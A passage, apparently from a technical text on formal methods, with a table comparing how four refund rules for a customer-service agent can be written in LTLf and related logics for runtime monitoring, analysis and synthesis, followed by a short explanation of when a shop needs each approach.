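| A: no refund before approval | LTLf | LTLf | LTLf, or GR(1) with a variable that records the approval |
| B: no refund above $50 | LTLf, with the comparison in code | LTLf with propositions for the thresholds | The same, plus Boolean abstraction if customers choose amounts that the agent must match |
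| C: at most $200 per session | LTLf, with the total in code | LTLf modulo theories with next-value terms, for which the search ends if amounts cannot be negative | An automaton with one state per total, or the total as an input with assumptions about its values |
| D: refunds only to accounts that have paid | LTLf, with the set of accounts in code | First-order temporal logic with one variable, or one LTLf rule per account if the list is fixed | One LTLf rule per account for a short fixed list |

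A shop that only wants to block forbidden refunds needs only the monitoring column. It needs the analysis column to compare two versions of rule C, because a formula that only reads the total from code does not describe how refunds change that total. Synthesis becomes useful when the shop adds duties, such as paying every refund the agent has promised.
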